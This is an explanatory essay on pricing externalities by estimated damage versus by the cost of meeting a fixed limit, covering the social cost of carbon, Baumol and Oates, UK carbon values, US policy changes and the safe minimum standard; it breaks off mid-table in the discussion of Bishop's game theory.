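# Pricing to meet a fixed limit versus pricing estimated damage: carbon values, safe minimum standards and AI risk budgets

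## Two ways to price a harm: by its damage or by the cost of meeting a limit

Governments sometimes put a price on an activity that harms third parties, such as burning coal or discharging waste into a river. They can estimate the damage that an extra unit of the activity does and charge that amount, or they can fix a limit on the activity and find the price that keeps it within the limit. Economists developed both methods for ordinary pollution, and climate policymakers have since adopted both for carbon dioxide (CO2). The same choice arises for other harms that are hard to quantify, possibly including a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

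Economists call a harm of this kind an externality, because it falls outside the bargain between buyer and seller. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou described how one person, while providing a paid service to another, can harm third parties who cannot obtain compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and made townspeople pay more for laundry, cleaning and artificial light. A factory owner who paid to prevent the smoke would have borne the whole cost but received little of the benefit. Pigou argued that the state could correct such problems by taxing harmful activities and subsidizing beneficial ones. His examples of such taxes were the special duties on alcohol and the British petrol duty.

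Later economists named the tax after Pigou and defined its level exactly. A Pigouvian tax equals marginal damage, the harm that one more unit of the activity does. Aldy, Krupnick and colleagues (2009) point out in *Designing Climate Mitigation Policy* that this means marginal damage at the best level of emissions, which may differ from marginal damage today. For CO2, marginal damage is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value of all future damage from emitting one more tonne. A price set equal to the SCC is a damage-based price.

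The marginal abatement cost (MAC) is the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions. It normally rises as emissions fall because, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) explains, emitters use up the cheap options first and then have to turn to expensive ones. A carbon price set at the MAC of meeting a given target is called a target-consistent price.

### A worked example

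Suppose that a country would emit 100 tonnes without any policy, and that its marginal abatement cost (MAC) in pounds per tonne is 100 minus emissions. The first tonne cut costs almost nothing and the last costs about £100. Suppose also that marginal damage in pounds per tonne equals emissions. At 80 tonnes, cutting one more tonne costs about £20 and avoids about £80 of damage, so the cut is clearly worth making. At 20 tonnes, the last cut cost about £80 and avoided only about £20 of damage. The best level of emissions, E, is where MAC equals marginal damage, so 100 − E = E and E is 50 tonnes. A tax of £50 per tonne reduces emissions to that level, because emitters make every cut that costs them less than the tax.

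If marginal damage is instead s times emissions, where the slope s measures how severe the harm is, the best level of emissions becomes 100/(1 + s) and the price becomes 100s/(1 + s). The price falls to about £33 if the slope is 0.5 and rises to £75 if it is 3. A government therefore has to know the slope to work out the price.

A government that has fixed a limit of 40 tonnes does not need to know the slope to set the price. The MAC at 40 tonnes is £60, so the price is £60 whatever the damage. But a government that does not know the damage may choose the wrong limit. The last column of the table gives the net loss from holding emissions at 40 tonnes when another level would have been best.

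| Slope of marginal damage | Best level (tonnes) | Damage-based price | Price of a 40-tonne limit | Net loss from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | £33 | £60 | £533 |
| 1 | 50 | £50 | £60 | £100 |
| 1.5 | 40 | £60 | £60 | £0 |
| 3 | 25 | £75 | £60 | £450 |

With a slope of 1, for instance, the cut from 50 to 40 tonnes costs £550 and avoids £450 of damage. With a slope of 3, the limit is too loose, and the country suffers £450 more in damage than it saves in abatement costs.

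A target-consistent price is also more sensitive to errors in estimated abatement costs. If the MAC turns out to be twice as high at every level, the price of the 40-tonne limit doubles from £60 to £120. The damage-based price, with a marginal damage slope of 1, rises only from £50 to £67, because the best response to more expensive abatement is to do less of it, which a fixed limit doesn't allow.

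The two prices come from two kinds of analysis. Cost-benefit analysis chooses the level of action by weighing its costs against the damage it avoids. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the target as given and finds the cheapest way to meet it. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, compared them in its 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Cost-benefit analysis requires explicit value judgements about how to weigh future generations against the present one, and poor countries against rich ones. Cost-effectiveness analysis also involves value judgements, but most of them go into choosing the goal. Because the goal fixes the total amount of abatement, the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits, affects only which measures a country takes and when.

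The IPCC also found that estimates of the SCC along an optimal path vary far more widely than estimates of the carbon price needed for a given climate goal. The narrower range helps anyone who needs a usable number, but it is narrower partly because the goal is taken as given. In the table, the target-consistent price is the same in all four rows and wrong in three of them.

### When the two prices agree

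In the table's third row the two methods give the same answer, because a limit of 40 tonnes happens to be the best level when the slope is 1.5. The UK's Department of Energy and Climate Change set out the general condition in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), when it moved the government from damage-based to target-consistent values. The best goal for greenhouse gas concentrations is the one at which the MAC equals the SCC in every period. If a government with perfect information chose that goal, the price that reflected the damage would also produce enough abatement to meet it.

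The department considered a third possible source for the number, the market price of emission permits. This price agrees with the other two only if a single trading scheme covers all emissions and its cap matches the best goal. The worked example shows why coverage matters if the country is split into two sectors, each with 50 tonnes of uncontrolled emissions and a MAC of twice the amount it cuts. Under one market and a limit of 40 tonnes, each sector emits 20 tonnes, the permit price is £60 and abatement costs £1,800 in total. If the government instead caps one sector at 30 tonnes and the other at 10, total emissions are the same but abatement costs £2,000. The MAC is then £40 in the first sector and £80 in the second, so there is no single market price to use.

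The department gave three reasons why the conditions failed in practice. First, no trading scheme covered the whole economy. Second, the best goal was hard to identify because damage costs were very uncertain and abatement costs were uncertain too, though somewhat less. Third, partly because of that difficulty, governments also based their targets on ethics and on international bargaining over who should cut how much, so the MAC could differ greatly between countries.

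A price based on damage and a price based on a limit may agree at one date but not later. Aldy and colleagues found in 2009 that most damage estimates, at roughly $5–25 a tonne, were close to the near-term price for holding atmospheric CO2 at 550 parts per million. Holding it at 450 parts per million required a price of $40–90 a tonne by 2025. These figures are now only of historical interest, but the review also compared how fast the prices rose. Marginal damage grew by 2–3 per cent a year in most studies, while the price of meeting a concentration target grew by about 5 per cent, so two prices that started equal would soon diverge.

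Whether to base a price on damage or on a limit is a separate choice from whether to use a tax or tradable permits. A government can set a tax at the level that meets a limit, and it can use a damage estimate to decide how many permits to issue. Aldy and colleagues point out that, without uncertainty or other market distortions, a tax and a cap lead to the same result if the cap equals the emissions that would remain under the tax.

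### Baumol and Oates: a standard first, then a price

The Princeton economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates (1971) argued in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* for starting from the limit because damage is hard to measure. They accepted Pigou's reasoning but held that nobody could calculate the taxes it called for. Pollution came from too many activities and affected too many people, and much of the harm, to health or to the look of a place, had no obvious money value.

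To set the correct tax, an authority has to know how much damage would remain after the right controls were in place, so even a perfect measurement of present damage would not have been enough. Baumol and Oates imagined a factory whose output does 50 cents of damage per unit now, but would do 20 cents once the owner had installed the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would push the reduction too far.

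Baumol and Oates doubted that an authority could always find the right tax, even in theory, by starting from present damage and correcting the tax as it goes. The worked example supports their doubt. With a slope of 1, marginal damage at 100 tonnes is £100. A tax of £100 ends all emissions, which brings marginal damage to zero. The authority then drops the tax, emissions return to 100 tonnes, and the cycle repeats. With a slope of 0.5, the same procedure settles on the right price of £33, but an authority that knew the slope would not need the procedure.

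They proposed instead to choose what they called "somewhat arbitrary" standards for an acceptable environment, such as a maximum sulphur dioxide content for a city's air, and then to tax emissions at whatever uniform rate achieved them. The authority would need to measure only the pollution, not the harm it caused, and would raise the tax if the air stayed too dirty.

The tax's advantage over a simple order to cut emissions is that it meets the standard at the lowest total cost. Suppose a city wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions and orders every factory to cut by half. If the last tonne costs £10 to remove at factory A and £100 at factory B, having A cut one more tonne and B one fewer saves about £90 and leaves total emissions unchanged. Under a uniform tax, the factories make such shifts without being told to, because each one cuts until its MAC equals the tax.

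Baumol and Oates supplied a formal proof. In condensed form, let C(z) be the lowest cost at which a plant can produce its given output while discharging waste z, and let k be the total discharge that the standard allows. Costs differ between plants, so each has its own C. To minimise the sum of all plants' costs subject to total waste of k, an authority would need

−C′(z) = λ for every plant,

where −C′(z) is the plant's MAC and λ is the same number throughout. A plant that faces a tax t minimises C(z) + tz, and so chooses z where −C′(z) = t. If the tax is just high enough to bring total waste down to k, then t equals λ and the plants' separate decisions satisfy the condition for least cost. The number λ is the shadow price of the limit: the amount by which total cost would fall if the authority loosened the limit by one unit. In the worked example it is £60.

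The proof does not require perfect competition, and it holds even for a monopolist or a company that puts growth ahead of profit, provided that the firm produces its chosen output as cheaply as it can, cannot influence the prices of its inputs and takes the tax rate as given. The paper cites only one comparison to show the size of the saving. In that case, from work on water quality by Allen Kneese and Blair Bower, uniform taxes cost about half as much as direct controls, but a single case cannot establish how much other places would save.

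The standard itself may still be a poor one. Baumol and Oates acknowledged that the lack of knowledge that leads a government to adopt a standard also leaves it unsure of the consequences. They wanted governments to use the method sparingly, only where pollution clearly does serious harm and reducing it does not take huge resources. In the worked example, cutting pollution from 100 tonnes to 40 costs £1,800 and avoids damage of £4,200 times the slope, so the limit is better than no policy for any slope above about 0.43. To justify the limit, a government has to be confident only that the slope is above that figure, whereas to set a correct Pigouvian tax it must know the slope itself. Rejecting the limit in such a case because it might not be optimal would be what Baumol and Oates called "perverse perfectionism".

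They also expected governments to revise their standards, for example by tightening one that proved cheaper to meet than expected. A government that kept adjusting its standard in this way, and judged costs and benefits accurately each time, would eventually reach the Pigouvian result, but only by making the judgements about damage that the method was meant to avoid.

Baumol and Oates did not claim to have invented the idea, though they found no earlier explicit statement of the least-cost result. According to *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, Kneese and Bower first suggested uniform taxes for meeting a standard in 1968, and John Dales suggested tradable permits the same year. The 1971 paper is the first clear case for the method in the narrower sense that Baumol and Oates stated the least-cost result outright, proved it and explained when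 a government should use the method.

### Carbon values and carbon prices

Baumol and Oates had in mind a tax that polluters would pay. Governments also assign a value to each tonne of emissions when they appraise policies, such as building a road or changing a heating regulation. This figure is called a carbon value, and nobody pays it. A carbon price is what an emitter pays, through a tax or for a permit. The Department of Energy and Climate Change observed that any decision to go ahead with a project or abandon it implies some value for its emissions, even if the government declines to use a carbon value.

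The UK derives its carbon values from its targets. In *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021), BEIS, then the business and energy department, broadly followed the method of the worked example. It established how much abatement the targets require, then read the corresponding cost from the MAC curve. The central value for 2025 is £273 a tonne in 2022 prices, with a range of 50 per cent either way. A policy that saves 1,000 tonnes that year is therefore credited with £273,000 in its appraisal, with a range of about £137,000 to £410,000.

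Firms in the UK Emissions Trading Scheme, which caps emissions from power stations, heavy industry and domestic flights, face much lower carbon prices. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2025* (2026) is a separate series for estimating what allowances will cost them. Argus Media reported government modelling figures for the scheme of £22–47 a tonne in 2026, which are not forecasts. The permit price and the carbon value can differ without either being wrong, because the permit price reflects current conditions in one market, while the carbon value reflects the cost of meeting targets that bind the whole economy. The North Sea Transition Authority, which regulates the UK's offshore oil and gas industry, therefore warns companies against using appraisal values to estimate what their emissions will cost them.

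How a carbon value is derived also affects what an appraisal measures. The Regulatory Policy Committee cites a 2025 amendment to clean heating rules, with a £153 million benefit from carbon savings, and a change to a fuel-bill discount scheme, with £70 million in carbon costs. The £153 million would be an estimate of climate harm avoided if the carbon value were based on damage, but with a target-consistent value it is the cost of abatement that the country no longer has to undertake elsewhere to meet its targets. If the country were going to miss those targets anyway, that saving would not exist, and ministers could learn little about the policy's benefit from the figure.

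Within government, a common carbon value stops one department from paying £300 to save a tonne while another turns down a saving at £50. Outside government, it has no effect until a tax, a permit scheme or a regulation turns it into an incentive. BEIS noted that the incentive may have to be larger than the carbon value where there are other barriers.

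## How a damage-based social cost of carbon is calculated

The worked example took the slope of marginal damage as given, but for CO2 economists have to estimate marginal damage, and most of the harm from a tonne emitted today lies decades or centuries ahead. They use integrated assessment models (IAMs), computer models that combine the economy, energy use and the climate. They run a model once on a projection of the future, and again on the same projection with an extra pulse of CO2 in a single year. The second run has slightly more warming and therefore slightly more damage. Economists discount the extra damage back to the year of the pulse and divide it by the number of tonnes in the pulse to get the SCC.

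As a simplified example, suppose that world income is $100 trillion a year, that the world has already warmed by 2 degrees, and that annual damage is 0.5 per cent of income times the square of the warming. Damage is then 2 per cent of income, and a small amount of further warming adds to it at a rate of $2 trillion a year per degree. One extra tonne of CO2 permanently warms the world by roughly half a trillionth of a degree, so it does about $1 of damage every year. The present value of $1 a year for ever is $1 divided by the discount rate, so the SCC is about $50 at a rate of 2 per cent, $33 at 3 per cent and $20 at 5 per cent.

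### From a pulse of emissions to warming

The damage from an extra tonne depends on how many people will be alive, how rich they will be and how much CO2 others will have emitted. If income in the simplified calculation grows by 1 per cent a year, damage grows with it, and the SCC at a 2 per cent discount rate doubles to $100.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled this uncertainty in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) by running its models 10,000 times. It drew population, income and emissions up to 2300 from probability distributions developed by the research institute Resources for the Future. These projections allow for climate policies that governments may adopt.

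The assumed path of emissions can change the SCC even within a single model. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, used the latest version of DICE, an IAM that Nordhaus first presented in 1990. They put the SCC at $66 a tonne on their baseline path and $50 on the path that best balances costs and benefits, where less warming causes less damage. With a two-degree limit, the SCC was $76, even though there is less warming still. The model treats a tight limit like a damage function that rises sharply at two degrees, so the $76 reflects the limit as well as the estimated harm.

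A climate model then converts emissions into warming. The EPA used FaIR, a simple model that reproduces the global temperatures of far more complex models and is fast enough to run thousands of times. Much of the uncertainty at this step is about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the atmosphere. FaIR's median is about 3 degrees, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 2.1 and a 5 per cent chance of more than 5. In DICE and the two other IAMs behind earlier US estimates, temperatures rose too slowly after a pulse of emissions. This delayed the estimated damage, so discounting reduced its present value more.

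### The damage function

A damage function converts warming into lost income, or into an equivalent sum for harms such as deaths. The simplified calculation used the square of the warming. If damage is instead 0.25 per cent of income times the cube of the warming, it is still 2 per cent of income at 2 degrees but rises more steeply after that. This raises the SCC at a 2 per cent discount rate from $50 to $75. At 4 degrees, damage is 16 per cent of income with the cubic function and 8 per cent with the square function. Economists have no observations of a world that warm to help them choose between the two functions.

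The EPA averaged the results of three damage functions. The Climate Impact Lab built the first, DSCIM, from local data on health, energy use, labour, farming and coasts. Resources for the Future built the second, GIVE, which estimates damage country by country in the same categories except labour. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner built the third in 2017 by statistically combining 20 earlier studies.

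For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a 2 per cent discount rate, the three functions gave $233, $219 and $238. This close agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the two detailed models, DSCIM and GIVE, differ on what the damage would be. Agriculture accounted for $4 of the DSCIM total and $103 of the GIVE total. Health damage was $179 in DSCIM and $104 in GIVE, and DSCIM also included $47 for lost labour productivity.

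### Discounting

Analysts discount future damage because a dollar invested today would grow, and because people in the future will probably be richer and value an extra dollar less. If damage in year t is D(t) and the discount rate is r, its present value is D(t)/(1 + r)^t. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $138 today at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and $8 at 5 per cent. Changing the rate by a few percentage points has relatively little effect on the present value of damage in the next decade, but over a century it can affect the estimate more than what climate scientists have learned about warming.

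The EPA set its rates with a formula from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928):

r = ρ + ηg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The term ρ is the pure rate of time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare just because they live later. In its central case the EPA used a ρ of 0.2 per cent and an η of 1.24, so growth of 1.5 per cent a year gives a discount rate of about 2.1 per cent. If growth stopped, the rate would fall to 0.2 per cent, and the $1,000 of damage would be worth about $820 today. The EPA applied the formula separately in each run, which gave damage more weight in futures where people were poor.

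Uncertainty about the discount rate also raises the present value of distant damage. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $370 today at the first rate and $52 at the second, for an average of $211. A single rate of about 1.6 per cent would give the same value, which is lower than the 2 per cent average of the two rates. The longer the period, the closer this equivalent rate comes to the lowest possible rate.

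Economists disagree about whether to derive the discount rate from markets or from ethics. The EPA relied mainly on interest rates on US government debt and checked the result against surveys of economists, in which the median answer was 2 per cent. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later generations less weight, which would make ρ zero. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a ρ of 0.1 per cent, solely to account for the chance that humanity might not survive, which implies about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. Such choices have a large effect on published estimates. Tol's *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025), a statistical analysis of those estimates, associates one extra percentage point of pure time preference with an SCC about $31 lower per tonne of CO2.

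### The estimates and their range

The EPA's central estimate was $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. The table shows how the estimate varied with the discount rate and the damage function. The discount rates are averages for the first ten years.

| Discount rate | DSCIM | GIVE | Howard and Sterner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $110 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $190 | $200 | $190 |
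| 1.5% | $330 | $310 | $370 | $340 |

Changing the discount rate by half a percentage point moved the estimate far more than changing the damage function did. The SCC also rises with the date of emission, to $230 a tonne for 2030 and $310 for 2050 in the central case, because later emissions do their damage in a warmer and richer world.

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, had estimated the cost at $185 a tonne, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $44 to $413, when the US government's figure was $51. They combined the GIVE damage functions with FaIR, the Resources for the Future projections and a 2 per cent discount rate. The EPA adopted all of these, so its $190 does not independently confirm their $185. It also added two other damage functions and had the work peer reviewed. In the EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge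 Questions* (2023), one reviewer, Cropper, called the work a huge advance.

More recent work has not narrowed the range. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) combined three discount rates, three warming paths and two damage functions, and its estimates ran from $26 to $1,800 a tonne. With Howard and Sterner's damage function and warming held to 2 degrees, the SCC was $93 at the high discount rate and $1,200 at the low one. Replacing that damage function with one by Nordhaus cut every estimate to slightly less than a third of its value. The warming path mattered least. At the middle discount rate, the SCC was $400 with 1.5 degrees of warming and $710 with 3 degrees.

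*Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* (2025) cites a synthesis of many models with a median SCC of about $63 and a mean, the figure needed for cost-benefit analysis, of $251. Dropping the lowest and highest 0.1 per cent of estimates reduces the mean to $195, so one estimate in 500 accounts for more than a fifth of the original mean.

### Omitted impacts

A damage function assigns a value of zero to any harm it omits. The EPA's estimates exclude most damage from changes in rainfall and extreme weather, as well as ocean acidification, conflict, migration and species loss. The health figures cover deaths from heat, cold and rising seas but not the spread of infectious disease. The coastal figures assume that local planners foresee sea level rise perfectly and always choose the cheapest response, which real planners rarely do.

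Another large gap is tipping points, thresholds beyond which a little more warming sets off a large and often irreversible change, such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The EPA cites Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021), who found that including eight tipping points raised the expected SCC by about 25 per cent. Most of that increase came from extra warming and sea level rise, and the estimate left out effects such as the loss of the Amazon's wildlife.

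The EPA judged that the omissions together probably make the estimate too low, although not every omission lowers it. Some modellers add 25 per cent to damage to allow for missing items. The EPA did not, and it also chose the version of Howard and Sterner's function that gave the lowest SCC. It is reasonable to treat $190 as a low estimate for a 2 per cent discount rate, though nobody knows how far it falls short.

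### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Omitted impacts could in principle be added one by one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman raised the more basic problem that the expected damage might not be finite. He called his result the dismal theorem.

One of the two main assumptions of Weitzman's dismal theorem is that the probability distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more severe. This fat tail can come from uncertainty about the distribution, even if the climate itself doesn't behave this way. Even if future consumption growth follows a normal distribution, economists have to estimate its width from limited data. Accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, which has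 fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but they remain fat with any finite amount.

The other assumption is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. Economists often make this assumption by setting the value of an extra dollar at C^(−η), where C is consumption and η is the same number as in Ramsey's formula. If η is 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves.

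The expected value of a future dollar is finite only if, as consumption falls, the probability of such low consumption shrinks faster than the value of a dollar rises. Suppose a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If each further halving is one-eighth as likely as the one before, each adds half as much to the expected value as the last (4 × 1/8), and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, each adds twice as much as the last (4 × 1/2), and the total grows without bound. A society that took this second result literally would give up almost any amount today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures.

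Weitzman kept the result finite by putting a floor under consumption, linked to the value that society places on its own survival. The result depends heavily on where the floor lies, and there are hardly any data on that. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that cuts off the tail of the probability distribution can look much more precise than it is, but he did not recommend unlimited spending.

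Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Besides a fat tail, it requires the value of an extra dollar to rise fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities. He found the assumption about near-zero consumption implausible, since it implies that people would pay almost anything to remove the tiniest risk of losing everything. They would spend nearly their whole income on deflecting an asteroid with a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting the Earth, and people do not behave that way. He also pointed out that governments can learn and change course. In his runs of DICE, catastrophe required a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and a failure to cut emissions, all at once.

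Nordhaus's objections are strong against the claim that expected damage is infinite, but weaker against the claim that it depends on outcomes about which there is little evidence, because a finite average can depend on such outcomes too. The EPA's estimate of $190 does not resolve either question. The agency valued consumption with the same C^(−η) formula, but an average of 10,000 runs is always finite, and its damage functions left out most catastrophes.

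### What a damage estimate is good for

Even an uncertain SCC can help a government judge whether a target is worth its cost, which a target-consistent price cannot do. The EPA's estimates for 2030 are $140, $230 and $380 a tonne at its three discount rates. If the last tonne cut under a target costs $100, the target passes at every rate and a tighter one would be justified. If it costs $500, the target fails at every rate, unless the impacts omitted from the estimates are large. At $300 the result depends on the discount rate, so the government knows it has to decide which rate to use. The EPA warned against using the cost of meeting a target as a substitute for the SCC in cost-benefit analysis.

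Researchers can also update an SCC as evidence changes. They can replace the climate model or add a new category of harm without rebuilding the rest of the calculation, and the new figure immediately applies to every policy that uses the SCC. New evidence about damage has no effect on a target-consistent price until the government revises the target. The drawback of an SCC's flexibility is that officials can also change the figure by changing the assumptions.

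### The US government's use and withdrawal of the SCC

Such changes have occurred in the United States. Federal agencies began to use the SCC regularly after an appeals court ruled in 2008 that the transport department could not ignore the value of cutting CO2 when it set fuel economy standards. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". From 2009 an interagency working group produced common figures. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and the EPA then counted mainly damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $1 today. President Biden restored the group in 2021.

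Trump disbanded the interagency working group again on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14154. On 5 May, Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). It told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and then only as far as the statute requires. Clark expected the cases in which agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions to be "few to none". Under the guidance, an agency that case law obliges to count emissions in tonnes should not convert them into dollars. If an appeals court holds that a statute does require a dollar figure, the agency should ask the Department of Justice whether it can decline to follow the ruling in other cases.

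Clark's main reason was that the uncertainties are too great. Some of those he listed are part of the calculation, such as the discount rate, economic growth and the link between warming and economic harm. He also listed whether emissions are changing the climate at all, but the scientific evidence that they are is far stronger than he implied. The journalist Lisa Friedman quoted the economist Michael Greenstone, an early advocate of the SCC, as saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

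Clark gave up on measuring damage, as Baumol and Oates had, but unlike them he did not use a standard instead. An agency that follows his guidance still has to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. If it counts the cost in dollars and leaves out the climate damage, it in effect values that damage at zero.

Clark also told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Even if agencies still used the SCC, this restriction would greatly reduce it. *Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* (2026) uses a range of $29–79 a tonne for damage within the United States from emissions in 2025, whereas the EPA's global figures imply about $210. Most of the harm from any country's emissions falls outside its borders, so if every government counted only domestic harm, all of them would set their carbon prices too low.

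In February 2026 the EPA went further and repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions, which the agency repealed at the same time. According to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorise vehicle standards to address global climate change, and that ending all US vehicle emissions would make no material difference to the global climate by 2100.

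The courts must decide whether the law requires a material difference, but a small effect on temperature can still do a lot of damage. In the simplified calculation, a billion tonnes of CO2 warm the world by 0.0005 degrees and do $50 billion of damage at a 2 per cent discount rate. The EPA estimated that the repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion but, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026), it did not estimate the costs to health and the environment.

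Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, and a coalition led by four state attorneys general followed in March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. In mid-August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained that the court had still not set a schedule for arguments on whether the repeal was lawful.

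## The safe minimum standard

Economists who study wildlife and soil faced damage they could not measure long before anyone tried to value carbon. Extinction is permanent, and nobody can work out today what a lost species would have been worth to people a century from now. In *Resource Conservation* (1952), Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, a German-born economist at the University of California, proposed a safe minimum standard that does not require such an estimate. Under this standard, society keeps a resource above the level at which its loss becomes irreversible. Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, traces the idea to German farm management, which treated care of the soil as part of running a farm well.

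### The critical zone

The rule applies to renewable resources that can collapse, such as animal and plant species, soil and groundwater. Ciriacy-Wantrup used the term critical zone for the range of depletion below which a decline "cannot be reversed economically under presently foreseeable conditions" (quoted in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, Seidl and Tisdell, 2000).

The word "economically" makes the rule stricter than a ban on extinction. Suppose a fish population dies out whatever anyone does once it falls below 500, and that between 500 and 1,000 only a breeding programme costing more than the fish are worth could restore it. The loss is biologically irreversible below 500 but economically irreversible below 1,000. Biologists cannot locate either threshold exactly, so the critical zone extends above 1,000, perhaps to 1,500, and the standard keeps the population above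 that. The economic threshold depends on technology, what people want and social institutions. A cheaper breeding programme, for example, would lower it. Seidl and Tisdell complain that several later economists treated the threshold as a number one could calculate and then approach, which leaves no margin for error.

Ciriacy-Wantrup stated the standard in physical terms, as climate negotiators later did with degrees of warming. For rivers he suggested enough dissolved oxygen to keep fish healthy, and he pointed out that this avoided putting a money value on cleaner water. He thought a single number was impractical for many resources because conditions vary so much from place to place, so for those he preferred to specify conservation practices that would keep the resource out of the critical zone.

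He still wanted society to meet the standard at the lowest total cost, as Baumol and Oates later did for pollution. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, stress that the standard is a goal and leaves the choice of instrument open. When Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop applied the idea to global warming in 1995, they chose a carbon tax to cut emissions.

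The case for accepting the standard depended on the assumption that it would cost little compared with the possible loss. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected this to be true for most species, because a small surviving population is enough to prevent extinction, as long as people act before the situation is desperate. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the assumption still holds. In the 1950s most conservation problems were local, and most uses of land and water probably met the standard already.

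### Bishop's clause and the California condor

In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), the Wisconsin economist Richard Bishop added an exception to the safe minimum standard, arguing that society should avoid extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large". He held that where costs become excessive is a question of fairness between generations.

In *The Economics of Endangered Species* (1977), he had explained why a clause was needed. Ciriacy-Wantrup had likened his standard to minimax, a rule from game theory that chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If the worst possible loss from an extinction is $300 million, minimax requires society to spend as much as $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. But people usually consider what protection costs. They insure a house against fire if the premium is low, and may go without insurance if it is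 very high.

Bishop applied the approach to the California condor, a vulture with about 50 birds left. Its last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas, and drilling there would almost certainly have driven the species to extinction. He estimated that saving it would cost about $3 million a year, mostly in forgone oil development. He thought this estimate was too high because it assumed that oil would stay at around $10 a barrel. A rising price would have reduced the cost of leaving the oil in the ground for later.

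Bishop did not estimate the condor's value. He noted that $3 million was perhaps 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum, and left the decision to the public. This comparison is a weak test because almost any single project looks small beside a national total. At the time, the US government listed 188 mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened, and saving them all at $3 million each would have cost $564 million a year. Bishop recognised the problem of cumulative cost but expected most species to be much cheaper to save, because few of them live above oil deposits.

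The economists John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher had reached a similar position from cost-benefit analysis. They wanted analysts to count the measurable benefits of preservation, such as recreation, and then allow for benefits that nobody could measure. One was existence value, the satisfaction people get from knowing that a species survives. Another was quasi-option value, the benefit of waiting for more information before taking an irreversible step.

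Suppose the measurable benefits of saving the condor fall $1 million a year short of the costs. Krutilla and Fisher would have the analyst judge whether the unmeasured benefits are probably worth at least that much. Bishop would instead have the public decide whether it is willing to give up $1 million a year, so nobody has to claim to know what the condor is worth.

### The dispute over game theory

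Bishop used minimax to justify the standard in his 1978 article, but he later came to doubt that it could. *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard* (Ready and Bishop, 1991) found that two equally plausible games gave opposite answers. In the following example, which uses invented numbers to show how, preserving a species costs 10, and a disease costs society 100 if there is no cure.

In the insurance game, the species certainly holds the cure, but an outbreak may or may not happen. If society preserves the species, it loses 10 either way. If it lets the species go extinct, it loses nothing without an outbreak and 100 with one. Preserving the species is the minimax choice because its worst loss is 10, compared with 100 for extinction.

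In the lottery game, the disease is certain to strike, but the species may or may not hold the cure. If society preserves the species and finds a cure, it loses only the 10 spent on preservation. If it preserves the species and there is no cure, it also loses 100 to the disease, for a total of 110. If it does not preserve the species, it loses 100 in any case. Under minimax, society would not preserve the species, because the worst possible loss is 110 with preservation and 100 without it.

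| Game and choice | Loss if the species proves useful | Loss if it proves useless | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: preserve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
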